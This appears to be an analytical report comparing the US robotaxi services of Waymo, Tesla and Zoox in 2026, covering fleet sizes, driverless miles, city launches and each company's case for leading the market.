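# Waymo's lead over Tesla and Zoox in the US robotaxi market in early 2026

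## The three services in February 2026

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software. At the start of 2026, Waymo, Tesla and Zoox ran the best-known robotaxi services in the United States. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, began in 2009 as a secret project inside Google. Tesla, Elon Musk's electric-car company, opened a service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Zoox, which Amazon bought in 2020, builds a small, box-shaped vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals and began offering public rides in Las Vegas in September 2025.

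By the end of February 2026, Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in cars with no employee inside. Tesla had a handful of such cars and a larger number that still carried an employee. Zoox had about 50 vehicles and did not charge for rides. Waymo was plainly ahead, but the size of its lead is hard to state because the companies counted different things, sometimes under the same name.

### Terms

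Robotaxi operations differ in whether a company employee rides in the car and where that person sits. A safety driver sits in the driver's seat and can take over the controls. Every Tesla ride in the San Francisco Bay Area had one. A safety monitor sits elsewhere in the car, usually in the front passenger seat, and can stop it or intervene. Most of Tesla's Austin cars had one. Driverless operation means driving on public roads with no company employee in the vehicle. Waymo calls this "fully autonomous" or "rider-only", and Tesla calls it "unsupervised". Staff may still watch a driverless car from a second vehicle behind it, called a chase car.

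The engineering body SAE grades driving automation by how much the system needs a human. A Level 2 system can steer, brake and accelerate, but a human must supervise it at all times. A Level 4 system needs no human within defined conditions, such as inside one mapped part of a city. Waymo and Zoox ran Level 4 services. For its Bay Area rides, Tesla used FSD (Supervised), short for Full Self-Driving, the Level 2 system it sells to car owners. In a filing of 13 February to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing in the state, Tesla (2026) said that customers learn when they sign up that a Level 2 system will be in use, and that the human driver decides when to switch it on and off. Tesla described its Austin service as autonomous in the same filing.

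Waymo had asked the commission to stop companies from marketing a Level 2 service as "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Tesla objected that California already had laws against misleading advertising and that the commission would exceed its authority. It also cited the state's vehicle code, which excludes Level 2 cars from the definition of an autonomous vehicle. That exclusion helped Tesla stay outside the rules for autonomous services, but it fits poorly with the Robotaxi brand under which Tesla offered the rides. A Tesla in San Francisco was at best a borderline robotaxi, because the software could drive but the person in the driver's seat was responsible for the driving.

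All three companies employ remote assistance agents, who help a driverless car when it meets a situation its software cannot resolve. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), and they answer the cars' requests without steering. Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The senator's staff asked seven companies, including these three, how often remote workers step in. All seven refused to answer, so outsiders cannot check how much help the cars get.

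A service area is the mapped zone where a company's robotaxis accept trips. A large service area doesn't necessarily mean high capacity. Tesla's service area in Austin had grown to roughly 245 square miles by the end of March 2026, about twelve times its original size, but Electrek (2026) found from social media sightings that only four to eight cars were running there without a safety monitor.

### Waymo

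On 24 February Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, the first time it had started public service in several cities at once. According to Waymo's *Ready to Ride*, the company at first invited only some of the tens of thousands of people in those cities who had downloaded its app, and planned to add more on a rolling basis before opening to everyone later in the year.

The launch brought Waymo to ten metropolitan areas. Its 400,000 weekly rides came from only the first six: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta and Austin, though news reports tended to print the two figures together. The Associated Press' *Waymo’s robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026) reported them separately and noted that people in Atlanta and Austin could book a Waymo only through Uber's app.

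Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times its 2024 total, and had passed 20 million since it began, according to *Accelerating our global growth*, the company's announcement of a $16 billion investment round. It averaged about 290,000 rides a week in 2025, so the rate in February was nearly 40 percent higher.

TTNews, a transport trade publication, reported in March that Waymo was charging fares around the clock in all ten markets. S&P Global Mobility, an automotive research firm, reported that Waymo had begun using freeways for early-access users in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo's cars also served the Phoenix and San Jose airports.

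Waymo's fleet was growing quickly. S&P Global Mobility put it at about 1,500 cars in May 2025 and 2,500 in November. Waymo's own figure for 17 February 2026 was 3,000, which is the best one for the end of that month, though some February articles still used the November figure. One of them, The Daily Upside's *Who Will Win the Robotaxi Wars?*, lists roughly 1,000 cars in San Francisco, 700 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. If that is right, nearly nine in ten of the 2,500 cars were in three of Waymo's ten metropolitan areas.

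### Tesla

Tesla ran two services under one brand, and they have to be kept separate.

In Austin, Tesla began with a safety monitor in every car. It gave its first paid rides without one on 22 January 2026, all in a single car, according to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Promised 1,000 Texas Robotaxis Last Year. It’s Nowhere Near That*. In a post that InsideEVs quoted, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's automated driving work, described the plan as "a few unsupervised vehicles mixed in" with the monitored fleet. On 28 January, Musk told investors that Tesla was choosing the rides more or less at random and had stopped using chase cars only about a day before, according to the call transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026).

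Tesla did not say how many cars "a few" meant, so outside counts usually come from Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website. The Daily Upside used it to report a total of 72 Tesla vehicles in Austin in mid-February, when most Tesla robotaxis still needed a monitor. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*, a later but undated article, used the same site to report that the number of cars without monitors had peaked at eight, that four of those had not appeared for 30 days, and that the Austin total had fallen to 37. These counts can miss cars, and the totals fluctuate. Still, they agree with Electrek's figure of four to eight at the end of March, and none of them suggests a driverless fleet of ten or more.

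The Bay Area service was larger but had no driverless cars, and it operated under a charter permit. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission told reporters that Tesla had neither received nor applied for approval to carry passengers autonomously. ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch* added that the charter permit did not allow autonomous vehicles even with a safety driver. The following spring, the status table in Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) still listed the Bay Area as "Safety Driver", while it listed Austin as "Ramping Unsupervised".

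On Tesla's January call, an investor asked what was holding back a fleet that public tracking put at about 200 vehicles. Musk answered that Tesla had "well over 500" vehicles carrying paid customers "between the Bay Area and Austin". Electrek's *Musk says Tesla could have 2 million robotaxis in a year* transcribes his reply and disputes it. Other outlets shortened the claim. In *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk’s xAI*, Mathews (2026) reported it as 500 robotaxis across the two areas, but added that nobody outside the company knew how many unsupervised rides had taken place.

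The figure of 500 working cars may well have been true, since it falls between two other counts. Robotaxi Tracker's mid-February total was 240, including 168 in the Bay Area, and a site of that kind could easily undercount. Benzinga reported that the California regulator had about 1,655 Tesla vehicles on its ride-hailing register in December 2025, though registration does not show that a car is in use.

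Tesla's figure of 500 is not comparable with Waymo's 3,000. Most of the Tesla cars that outsiders could find were in the Bay Area with a person in the driver's seat, which makes them closer to an Uber whose driver uses a driver-assistance system than to a Waymo. Most of the rest had a monitor. A smaller problem is that Waymo gave the size of its whole fleet, while Musk counted only cars carrying paying customers, a number he said varied with demand and time of day, according to MarketBeat's summary of the call. A count of Tesla's whole fleet would presumably have been higher. Waymo's fleet is six times the size of Tesla's by the companies' own figures, but 375 times the size if only driverless cars are counted and Tesla is credited with all eight that it might have had.

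### Zoox

Zoox's robotaxis were all driverless, but the company did not charge fares. It offered rides in parts of Las Vegas and, from November 2025, in parts of San Francisco to people it admitted from a waitlist. InsideEVs put the fleet at roughly 50 vehicles in autumn 2025, most of them in Las Vegas, and it was still about that size in January 2026.

Zoox's rides were free because the company lacked permission to charge. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) in September 2025 that paid rides would follow regulatory approval, and the company dropped its plan to begin them by the end of the year. Zoox operated under a federal exemption for demonstrations. In a March 2026 letter to Senator Markey, its general counsel described the exemption as the first that the road safety regulator had given to a domestic manufacturer. Zoox co-founder Jesse Levinson said in December 2025 that revenue meaningful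 to Amazon was at least several years away, according to Fortune (2025).

### How large the lead was

The table gives the position at the end of February 2026, or the nearest date for which there is a figure.

| | Waymo | Tesla, Austin | Tesla, Bay Area | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee in the car | None | Safety monitor in most cars | Safety driver in every car | None |
| Metropolitan areas with public riders | 10 (the newest 4 by invitation) | 1 | 1 | 2 (1 with a waitlist) |
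| Fares | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vehicles | About 3,000 | About 72 | About 168 | About 50 |
| Driverless vehicles | About 3,000 | 8 at most | 0 | About 50 |
| Rides | Over 400,000 a week | No figure | No figure | Over 350,000 riders in total by spring |
| Driverless miles to date | Over 200 million | No figure | 0 | Between 1 and 2 million |

Waymo's lead is smallest when measured by the number of cities served, with ten for Waymo and two each for Tesla and Zoox. This measure is also the easiest to inflate, since a company can open a city with a few cars and a short list of guests. S&P Global Mobility used a looser definition that nearly closes the gap, counting Zoox as "active" in eight cities in late 2025, though Zoox was only testing in most of them. Counting only cities with driverless service widens the gap with Tesla, which was driverless only in Austin.

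Waymo had about 60 times as many vehicles as Zoox. It had about 12 times as many as Tesla by the tracker's total, and hundreds of times as many counting only driverless cars.

Rides are harder to compare because Zoox reported riders, and several people can share a ride. EV Magazine's *Zoox Robotaxi is Expanding in Las Vegas and San Francisco* reports that Zoox had carried more than 350,000 riders by spring 2026, or roughly 12,000 a week since its launch. Waymo's rides in an average week therefore outnumbered the riders Zoox had carried in half a year, and its weekly lead was at least 30 to one.

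The gap between the services is widest in miles driven. Waymo's cars had covered over 200 million driverless miles and were adding more than four million a week. Zoox passed its first million around the start of December and was near two million by spring. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) puts Tesla's total at about 800,000 paid miles by mid-February, a distance Waymo's cars covered in a day and a half.

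Even this comparison overstates Tesla's driverless mileage, because the 800,000 miles include those driven with an employee in the car. Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026) records that Tesla had already passed 600,000 miles when it reported its results on 28 January. It had started giving driverless rides less than a week earlier, so nearly all of those miles had an employee in the car. Waymo's cars averaged about 190 miles a day each. If Tesla had run eight driverless cars at that rate every day from 22 January to the end of February, they would have covered about 58,000 miles, a rough ceiling for its driverless total. Waymo's fleet drove that far in about two and a half hours.

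Which company came second also depends on the measure. Tesla was second by total vehicles and was the only rival charging fares. Zoox was second by a wide margin in both driverless vehicles and driverless miles. Weekly driverless rides are probably the best single measure of who could run a taxi business without paying someone to sit in each car. Cumulative miles partly reflect an early start, and fleet counts can include cars that are little used.

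The Associated Press reported on 24 February that Tesla and Zoox were "still testing their vehicles in only a few U.S. cities". That is a fair description of Tesla's driverless cars, and close to the company's own account. Vaibhav Taneja, Tesla's chief financial officer, told investors in January that the company was "still doing a lot of validation testing" and that its revenue and cost per mile were not yet worth discussing. The AP's description does not fit Tesla's Bay Area service, which sold ordinary charter rides with a driver.

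The phrase fits Zoox less well, because members of the public had been riding in its vehicles with no employee aboard since September, which is more than most people mean by a test. "Demonstration", the word in its federal exemption, is more accurate. Waymo also limited access in Dallas, where people waiting for an invitation were in much the same position as those on Zoox's waitlist in San Francisco.

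Neither Tesla nor Zoox had a sizeable service that was both driverless and paid. In December 2025, S&P Global Mobility called Waymo the only operator offering paid, fully driverless rides. That stopped being strictly true on 22 January, when Tesla's few cars in Austin met both conditions. On 24 February, Waymo made the narrower claim that it was the only company running such a service successfully "at scale in multiple complex urban environments". That was correct, since Tesla was driverless in only one city and Zoox's rides were free.

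## The case that Waymo's lead was earned and would last

Waymo and its investors say it leads because only Waymo had spent the years needed to prove that robotaxi software is safe when nobody in the car can correct it. They consider this much harder than making software that drives well on an ordinary day. Jared Middleman of Dragoneer, an investment firm, gave a bold version of this view in Waymo's February funding announcement, saying that Waymo had taught a car to drive better than any human or competing system and that "we believe that lead will endure". Dragoneer had just helped to lead the investment round, so Middleman was not a neutral judge, but Waymo's history gives the argument some support.

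### From Google project to robotaxi service

Google started the project in January 2009. In autumn 2015 a blind man took a one-off ride alone through Austin in a prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. Regular driverless testing began two years later, with minivans in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix.

Waymo opened a ride service around Phoenix in December 2018, with safety drivers in the cars. A small group of early riders began travelling without safety drivers in the summer of 2019, and Waymo extended this to all public riders in October 2020, according to the *Autonomous Driving FAQ* from Let's Talk Self-Driving, a public-education campaign that Waymo started. Going from driverless tests to a driverless service that anyone could use took Waymo three years, even in an area with fairly easy roads.

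San Francisco was harder. Selected members of the public began riding there in August 2021 with a specialist in the car. Waymo's *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay* (2022) reports that the first passenger to ride without a driver was a Waymo engineer. The service opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 and in Los Angeles that November. It opened in Austin in March 2025 and in Atlanta that June.

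Waymo rebuilt its system between its Chandler service and its San Francisco service. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-CEO, who joined the project in 2009, described the change on the podcast Cheeky Pint in March 2026. The minivans in Chandler used many small AI models focused on that area. For the next generation, Waymo collected data from all over the United States and made AI the core of the system. Dolgov also said Waymo could not have succeeded in 2015 because the necessary advances in AI and computing had not happened yet.

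This weakens any claim that Waymo was 17 years ahead. A company that started in 2020 would have had those advances from the beginning. Rivals could not so easily get Waymo's eight years of experience running cars with nobody at the wheel.

Another American company, General Motors' Cruise, also got that far, running robotaxis until a serious accident in 2023. It was not fully open with federal investigators afterwards, and General Motors later shut the service down, as The Economist's *The trillion-dollar robotaxi race* recounts. Part of Waymo's lead in 2026 therefore came from Cruise's collapse. Waymo can take some credit for avoiding a similar disaster, but the gap might have looked much smaller if Cruise had survived.

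### Why the last part is the hardest

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that works 99 percent of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9 percent has three. Each extra nine cuts failures to a tenth. Dolgov's rule of thumb is that each one also takes ten times as much work, which makes self-driving "deceptively easy to get started" and very hard to finish.

This matters more without a driver. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. A car owner who drives that far in a year would have to correct it once, and might think highly of it. Waymo's fleet drives four million miles a week, so it would make 400 such mistakes every week, with nobody in the driver's seat to correct them.

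Dolgov gave the example of EMMA, a Waymo research project in which engineers took a general AI model that could already interpret images and text and trained it to produce a path for a car instead of words. The resulting model drove well in normal conditions. Dolgov said this approach might be enough for a driver-assistance product but was orders of magnitude short of what a driverless car needs.

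Waymo trains three large models from a common base. One drives, one simulates traffic, and one, called the critic, finds notable events and rates how well the car behaved. Waymo then compresses them into smaller, faster models. The driving model practises in the simulator and learns from the critic's scores. Copying human drivers is not enough, according to Dolgov. A system that only copies is trained mostly on situations that competent drivers get into, so a small mistake can put it in a situation its examples do not cover. In simulation, the driving model can make such mistakes many times and learn to recover.

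Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites the company's crash record as evidence that its AI is safe, claiming less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers.

*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026), published in August, went further. Its tenth lesson was that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit", a peak that looks like the top only from below. Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Tesla was taking exactly that route. Dolgov had been more careful in March. He called driver assistance and full autonomy two fundamentally different problems, but added, "I don't want to say you can't make the jump". His version is easier to defend because Tesla was already giving some driverless rides by then, though those rides did not settle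 whether its cars were safe enough to run in large numbers.

### How Waymo opens a city

Waymo follows much the same routine in each new city:

1. Staff map the streets in three dimensions. Chris Bonelli, a Waymo communications manager, told the San Antonio television station KSAT (2026) that the map records details such as turn-only lanes, complex intersections and changes of speed.
2. The software drives with a specialist behind the wheel. Waymo compares the results with a baseline it already trusts, looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software where it needs to.
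3. The cars drive with nobody at the wheel.
4. Waymo employees ride in them.
5. Invited members of the public ride.
6. The service opens to everyone.

The stages overlap. In Denver, Waymo started collecting 3D data and testing in September 2025. By August 2026, residents had seen cars with a person in the driver's seat who was not driving, cars with only passengers and empty cars, according to The Colorado Sun (2026).

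Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) says that removing the human had become "routine" and that the company was bringing the service to riders faster than ever. The launch dates support this. The table shows the time from the first driverless driving in a city to the day anyone could book a ride.

| City | Driverless driving began | Open to everyone | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix area | Autumn 2017 | October 2020 | 3 years |
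| San Francisco | March 2022 | June 2024 | 27 months |
| Miami | November 2025 | April 2026 | 5 months |
| Orlando | About December 2025 | April 2026 | 4 months |
| Dallas | About December 2025 | August 2026 | 8 months |
| Houston | About December 2025 | August 2026 | 8 months |
| San Antonio | About December 2025 | October 2026 | 10 months |
| Nashville | By March 2026 | June 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
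| San Diego and Tampa | July 2026 | October 2026 | 3 months |

Regulation accounted for part of the wait in San Francisco, since Waymo did not apply for its last California permit until December 2022. Even so, a drop from more than two years to three months is large.

Dolgov made the improvement sound larger still. He said Waymo had needed about eight years from its first driverless operation to reach public riders in four cities, and then "we just launched four in one day". The comparison is unfair to the earlier cities, because each of the four launches on 24 February followed about three months of driverless driving and a longer period of preparation. The new services were also open only to invited riders. Waymo opened Dallas to everyone on 4 August, more than five months later (Waymo, 2026).

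Denver gives a better idea of how long the whole process takes. Quartz (2026) reported on 8 July that Waymo was about to start driverless operation there for employees, and people on a waitlist could ride from 1 September, about eight weeks later. Mapping and staffed driving had already taken about ten months. Waymo had become very quick at the final stages, but a new city still needed about a year in all.

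Progress was also uneven. Waymo went from invited riders to everyone in seven weeks in Orlando and 33 in San Antonio, though it had started in both cities on the same day. If the software were the only constraint, the two rollouts should have taken a similar amount of time. The supply of cars, local staffing or Waymo's priorities probably explain much of the gap.

Once Waymo opens in a city, it can expand its service area there quickly. In October 2026 it added nearly 250 square miles in five markets within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), more than the 218 square miles it served in total in February 2024.

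Waymo still expanded more slowly than its investors expected. The venture capital firm Sequoia, which also led the February investment round, wrote in *Partnering with Waymo to Reshape how the World Moves* that the company was targeting 20 additional cities in 2026. By the end of October, Waymo had opened nine, two of them with a waitlist. Waymo itself had promised only to lay the groundwork for more than 20.

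### The data advantage

Konstantine Buhler, a partner at Sequoia, credited Waymo with a "compounding data advantage". Sequoia argued that every mile makes the system safer and each city adds value for the next. This advantage would protect Waymo only if the company learns things from its miles that rivals cannot learn more cheaply, and if those lessons carry over from one city to another.

Tesla owners had driven more than 12 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) by July 2026, according to The Road to Autonomy's newsletter issue *Not All Miles Are Created Equal*. Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla's total was about 44 times as large, so the claim that Waymo has an advantage depends on a driverless mile being worth far more than a supervised one.

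There are good reasons to think driverless miles are more informative than supervised ones. When a human takes over, the record cannot show whether the software would have recovered or crashed, and cautious drivers also take over when they do not need to. A driverless car has to deal with the situation, with remote assistance if necessary, and its record includes the outcome.

A driverless taxi service also faces problems that a supervised private car rarely does. Dolgov mentioned choosing where to stop for a passenger without blocking a driveway, and agreed that understanding how people treat the cars still needed work. Waymo's driverless miles produce a crash record that shows how the software performs without a human driver's help. The record is more useful as evidence for regulators and the public than as training material, but a company needs it to show that its system is safe.

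Supervised miles are still quite useful, though. When a driver takes over, the software may have made a mistake, and engineers can simulate what would have happened otherwise. Tesla's 12 billion miles must also include many more rare events, from many more places, than Waymo's cars have encountered. Waymo relies heavily on simulation to fill gaps in its own training and testing, so simulation can presumably fill some for Tesla too.

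"Compounding" also fits poorly with Dolgov's rule about nines. If the work in that rule were measured in miles, Waymo would need about 2.7 billion driverless miles to gain one more nine, which would take 12 years at its spring 2026 average of 3.9 million miles a week. Doubling its total would gain only about a third of a nine. The rule is about engineering effort, so this is a rough illustration, but it suggests that the leader learns less from each extra mile than a company just starting out. Waymo's data advantage can keep growing only if its fleet grows very fast or its engineers get better at using what the fleet records.

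The evidence that lessons carry over between cities is stronger. Waymo (2023) reported that testing in Miami's rain had been key to running driverless cars in wet weather in California and Phoenix. By late 2025 it said that the local peculiarities it had to handle were "becoming fewer with every city", though it published no count of them. The shorter launch times are consistent with that claim, but also with the simpler explanation that Waymo had more money, more staff and more practice at launching in new cities.

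Dolgov said that Waymo thinks less about cities than about conditions such as freeways, fog, snow and dense traffic. On this view, Tampa was easier than London because Waymo already knew Miami and Orlando. Driving on the left is fairly simple for a computer, Dolgov said, but Waymo still had to collect data in London, adapt its San Francisco system and test it. He said cold winters are among the conditions where experience elsewhere helps least, because the cars need heated and self-cleaning sensors and have to handle slippery roads. Almost all the cities where Waymo had opened by the end of October 2026 have mild winters. The clearest exception is Denver, which opened in September.

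Faults carry over as well. In June 2026 Waymo recalled about 3,900 robotaxis after some drove into freeway construction zones, according to a CNBC report quoted in The Road to Autonomy's *The Great Butter War Comes for Autonomy*. That was roughly its whole fleet. A company that runs similar software everywhere can fix a problem across all its vehicles at once, but the same problem can also force it to slow down everywhere.

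### Where an outside ranking put Waymo

On 17 June 2026, Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* published the first results of an index from Autnmy AI, the research and advisory firm behind The Road to Autonomy. Waymo ranked first, followed by the Chinese companies Apollo Go (owned by Baidu), Pony.ai and WeRide. Tesla was fifth, and Zoox did not make the top five.

The index scores each company from 0 to 100 on autonomous operations, scale, revenue, commercial partnerships, manufacturing and safety transparency. The first three make up 70 percent of the total, which largely explains the ranking. Zoox gave free rides, so it was bound to score poorly on revenue, and Tesla's many supervised rides counted for little. The safety score measures how much a company discloses, not how safely its cars drive.

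Outsiders cannot check the results because the algorithm is proprietary. The Road to Autonomy says it uses only public and licensed data and updates the scores every 12 hours. By the newsletter's own account, the technology site TechCrunch reported two days after Axios that the index had Apollo Go ahead of Waymo. The frequent updates could explain the difference, but a top ranking that changes within two days means little. Axios also had to correct its article, which originally gave Waymo half its actual weekly rides and fewer than half its vehicles.

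The ranking's broad finding is more believable than its exact order. InsideEVs' *China And The U.S. Are Racing To Deploy Robotaxis* likewise described Apollo Go as comparable to Waymo in scale and active in many more cities. None of the three Chinese companies was competing with Waymo for American passengers, so the ranking doesn't affect Waymo's lead in the United States. But it does weaken the idea that only Waymo's long history could produce such a service, since Baidu launched Apollo Go in 2019, ten years after Google started its project.

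### The objection from a cheaper rival

Even if Waymo earned its lead, a company with lower costs could take it. Once two services are safe enough for regulators and passengers, further safety improvements may win few customers, and price and waiting time will matter more. Lew (2025), in *Chinese robotaxi companies rivaling Waymo*, put the cost of the latest Apollo Go car at about $28,800. The Economist reported estimates of $130,000 to $200,000 for each of Waymo's. Elon Musk was betting that Tesla could also undercut Waymo by using only cameras and software.

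Passengers in cities where Waymo launched first can still switch to a rival by opening another app. The Economist cited estimates that Uber had 45 million monthly users in late 2025 and Waymo had one million. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo depended on Uber for its bookings.

Events in Austin soon tested the objection and showed that a head start in one city can disappear quickly. Waymo had been open there for ten months when Tesla's driverless rides began. In the week ending 18 October 2026, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin, more than Waymo's weekly average of 406,000 there between April and June. Musk said it "was never a real contest". Lambert countered that this compared Tesla's best week with a figure about four months old, and that Waymo was still driving about seven times as far as Tesla across the country. Both points are fair, but Tesla had at most eight driverless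 cars in February and took less than nine months to match Waymo's spring mileage in Austin.

Tesla's supporters have argued for years that Tesla's software could drive anywhere, while Waymo had to tailor its own to each city. Waymo disputes that it is limited in this way, and at the February launches it described its system as "generalizable technology", as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Opens Up Service in Orlando, Dallas, Houston, & San Antonio* (2026). Its shorter launch times partly support that description, but Waymo still has to make a detailed map of each city before opening there.

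Waymo argues more broadly that a cheaper rival must first become safe enough, and that better AI will not let it skip that slow process. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, made this case in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car cannot "hit refresh" after a mistake. Axios noted that the safety standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would also favour the company with the longest record, and that rapid advances in AI could still prove Waymo wrong.

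Dolgov said that Waymo's sixth-generation equipment costs a fraction of what the previous generation did, and about as much as an expensive driver-assistance system, while running much the same software. He gave no price. Cheaper sensors don't remove the cost of looking after the cars. In March 2026 people still cleaned them and plugged in their charging cables by hand, and a rival with a cheaper car would have to pay for that work too.

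## Tesla's case that the lead was temporary

Tesla's executives thought Tesla could skip much of the slow work behind Waymo's lead. They planned to train one driving system on data from customers' driving, put it into cars that Tesla already mass-produces, and open new cities with little local preparation. They also planned to let owners add their own cars to the fleet later.

The system turns camera images into steering, braking and acceleration commands. Ashok Elluswamy called this "pixels in, controls out" on Tesla's July 2026 investor call, according to a transcript from AllMind (2026). The system learns from human driving, and Tesla then trains it to handle rare situations using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by practising for rewards. Elluswamy said the same models would run in the Model Y, Tesla's best-selling car, and the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering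 wheel or pedals. He also thought Tesla had disproved the experts who said driverless cars need lidar, radar and detailed maps.

If the plan worked, Waymo's numbers in February would matter little. Tesla built 408,386 vehicles in the first quarter of 2026, or about 4,500 a day, so Waymo's whole fleet of 3,000 was less than a day's output. Cars that Tesla had already sold could also serve as robotaxis. Musk told investors in January that "millions of cars" already had AI4, the onboard computer he considered good enough, according to VectorShift's transcript. Out of every million of those cars, Tesla would need the owners of only 3,000, or 0.3%, to take part to match Waymo's fleet. Musk also expected a robotaxi to work 50 or 60 hours a week, about five times as long as a car that someone drives.

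Waymo's presence in ten metropolitan areas would do little to protect its lead either. Elluswamy expected the time Tesla needed to launch in a new city to "trend towards zero", until it could open whole states at once.

Tesla's case assumes that training on supervised miles is enough for the system to drive unsupervised, that the same system works everywhere, and that a factory can supply cars as soon as the software is ready.

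### Learning from supervised miles

Tesla's customers had driven six billion miles with FSD (Supervised) by October 2025, according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), and twice as many by July 2026. If those miles are enough, Tesla should be able to multiply the number of its driverless cars without years of driverless testing, and serious crashes should stay rare as the fleet grows. A rising crash rate would be evidence that the miles are not enough, as would a long period in which Tesla had plenty of cars and permission to run them but did not trust the software to drive them.

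On Tesla's July 2026 call with analysts, one from Wells Fargo asked why the company still had only dozens of driverless cars. Musk had already told another analyst that the "march of nines", the slow climb in reliability that Waymo's Dolgov had also described, was probably the only thing holding back growth. Tesla's supervised miles had not yet made its cars reliable enough to remove that limit.

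Musk also worried that injuring even one person would make headlines worldwide and bring an immediate clampdown from regulators. A company with that worry might hold back software that was already safer than a human driver, so Tesla's small fleet does not prove that its software was bad.

On safety, Elluswamy said Tesla had covered more than 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents", though Tesla itself decided which incidents were notable. That was a good start, but the sample was too small to prove much. At a rough rate of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, an average American driver would have nearly an even chance of going that far without one.

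### The same system everywhere

Tesla could confirm that its system works everywhere by opening quickly in places with snow or unusual roads, and by serving every part of each city equally well. Months of local preparation, or service areas that leave out difficult streets, would suggest that the system still needs help.

Tesla spread its first driverless cars thinly across cities. Elluswamy told the Wells Fargo analyst that the company wanted to prove its software worked in many cities "without too much effort per city". Vaibhav Taneja added that Tesla wanted to find operational problems while the fleet was small. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, pointed to the different rules in each city and state.

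Spreading the cars across cities is a sensible way for Tesla to learn whether its software works in different places, but a few cars in each city will not encounter enough rare events to show that it is reliable. In late May, Dallas and Houston each had about six driverless Teslas, according to tracker figures reported by InsideEVs.

By mid-November Tesla had driverless service in eight metropolitan areas, all in Texas and Florida. In *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, Kothari attributes this to lighter regulation in those states. Both also have mild winters, so Tesla's launches provide little evidence of how well its robotaxis would drive in ice and snow.

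Coverage within a city could be patchy too. In October, Tesla enlarged its Houston service area into the shape of a rocket but had only 34 cars to serve it (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*). The creator of Robotaxi Tracker then found downtown locations inside the map that Tesla would not serve (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’*). Tesla's app also quoted 40 minutes for a two-block trip. These gaps count against the premise, though Tesla may have had good reasons to avoid some streets.

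The Cybercab also tested the premise. Musk said in July that its chassis was new, so Tesla had to collect driving data in Cybercabs fitted with steering wheels and pedals before it could put many on the road. Much of the system evidently carried over, since Cybercabs were carrying passengers in Austin less than two months later, but the software still needed extra driving data for the new vehicle despite having been trained on data from millions of other Teslas.

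### Cars from the factory

Nobody seriously doubted that Tesla could build cars. Moravy told investors in January that the company had an advantage in cost and in manufacturing at scale "that really no one else has". The premise that Tesla could build enough cars would fail if it had reliable software and cities open to its service but had to wait for vehicles.

In early 2026 Tesla was building thousands of cars a day, but it had only 42 driverless cars in Texas at the end of May. Elluswamy said Tesla had roughly matched its Cybercab manufacturing targets to the expected growth in driverless miles, which suggests that the pace of production depended on progress in the software.

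Once Tesla wanted more robotaxis, it added them fairly quickly. Condon reported in *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears* that Tesla sent dozens of Cybercabs onto the streets of Austin on 3 September. By early December, Robotaxi Tracker counted more than 1,300 vehicles in Tesla's fleet, as Kothari reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

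Tesla still needs permission to operate the cars it builds. It asked Nevada for up to 5,000 robotaxis in Las Vegas, and the regulator granted 10 (Popa, 2026, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*).

### Owners' cars

Since 2016, Musk has talked about owners earning money from self-driving Teslas. In January 2026 he compared the idea to Airbnb. Owners would add their cars to the fleet when they did not need them and take them back when they did. He suggested that many could earn more than their lease cost. The plan appeals to Tesla because it could expand without paying for every car.

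In October 2026 Tesla set the second quarter of 2027 as its target for adding the first customer-owned Model Ys to its Robotaxi fleet. It had still not explained what owners would earn or how insurance would work, according to Pranob Mehrotra (2026) in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*. Without those terms, nobody can tell how many owners would take part. Some would probably want to use their cars during the same busy hours when passengers want taxis, and others would not want strangers in their cars at any price.

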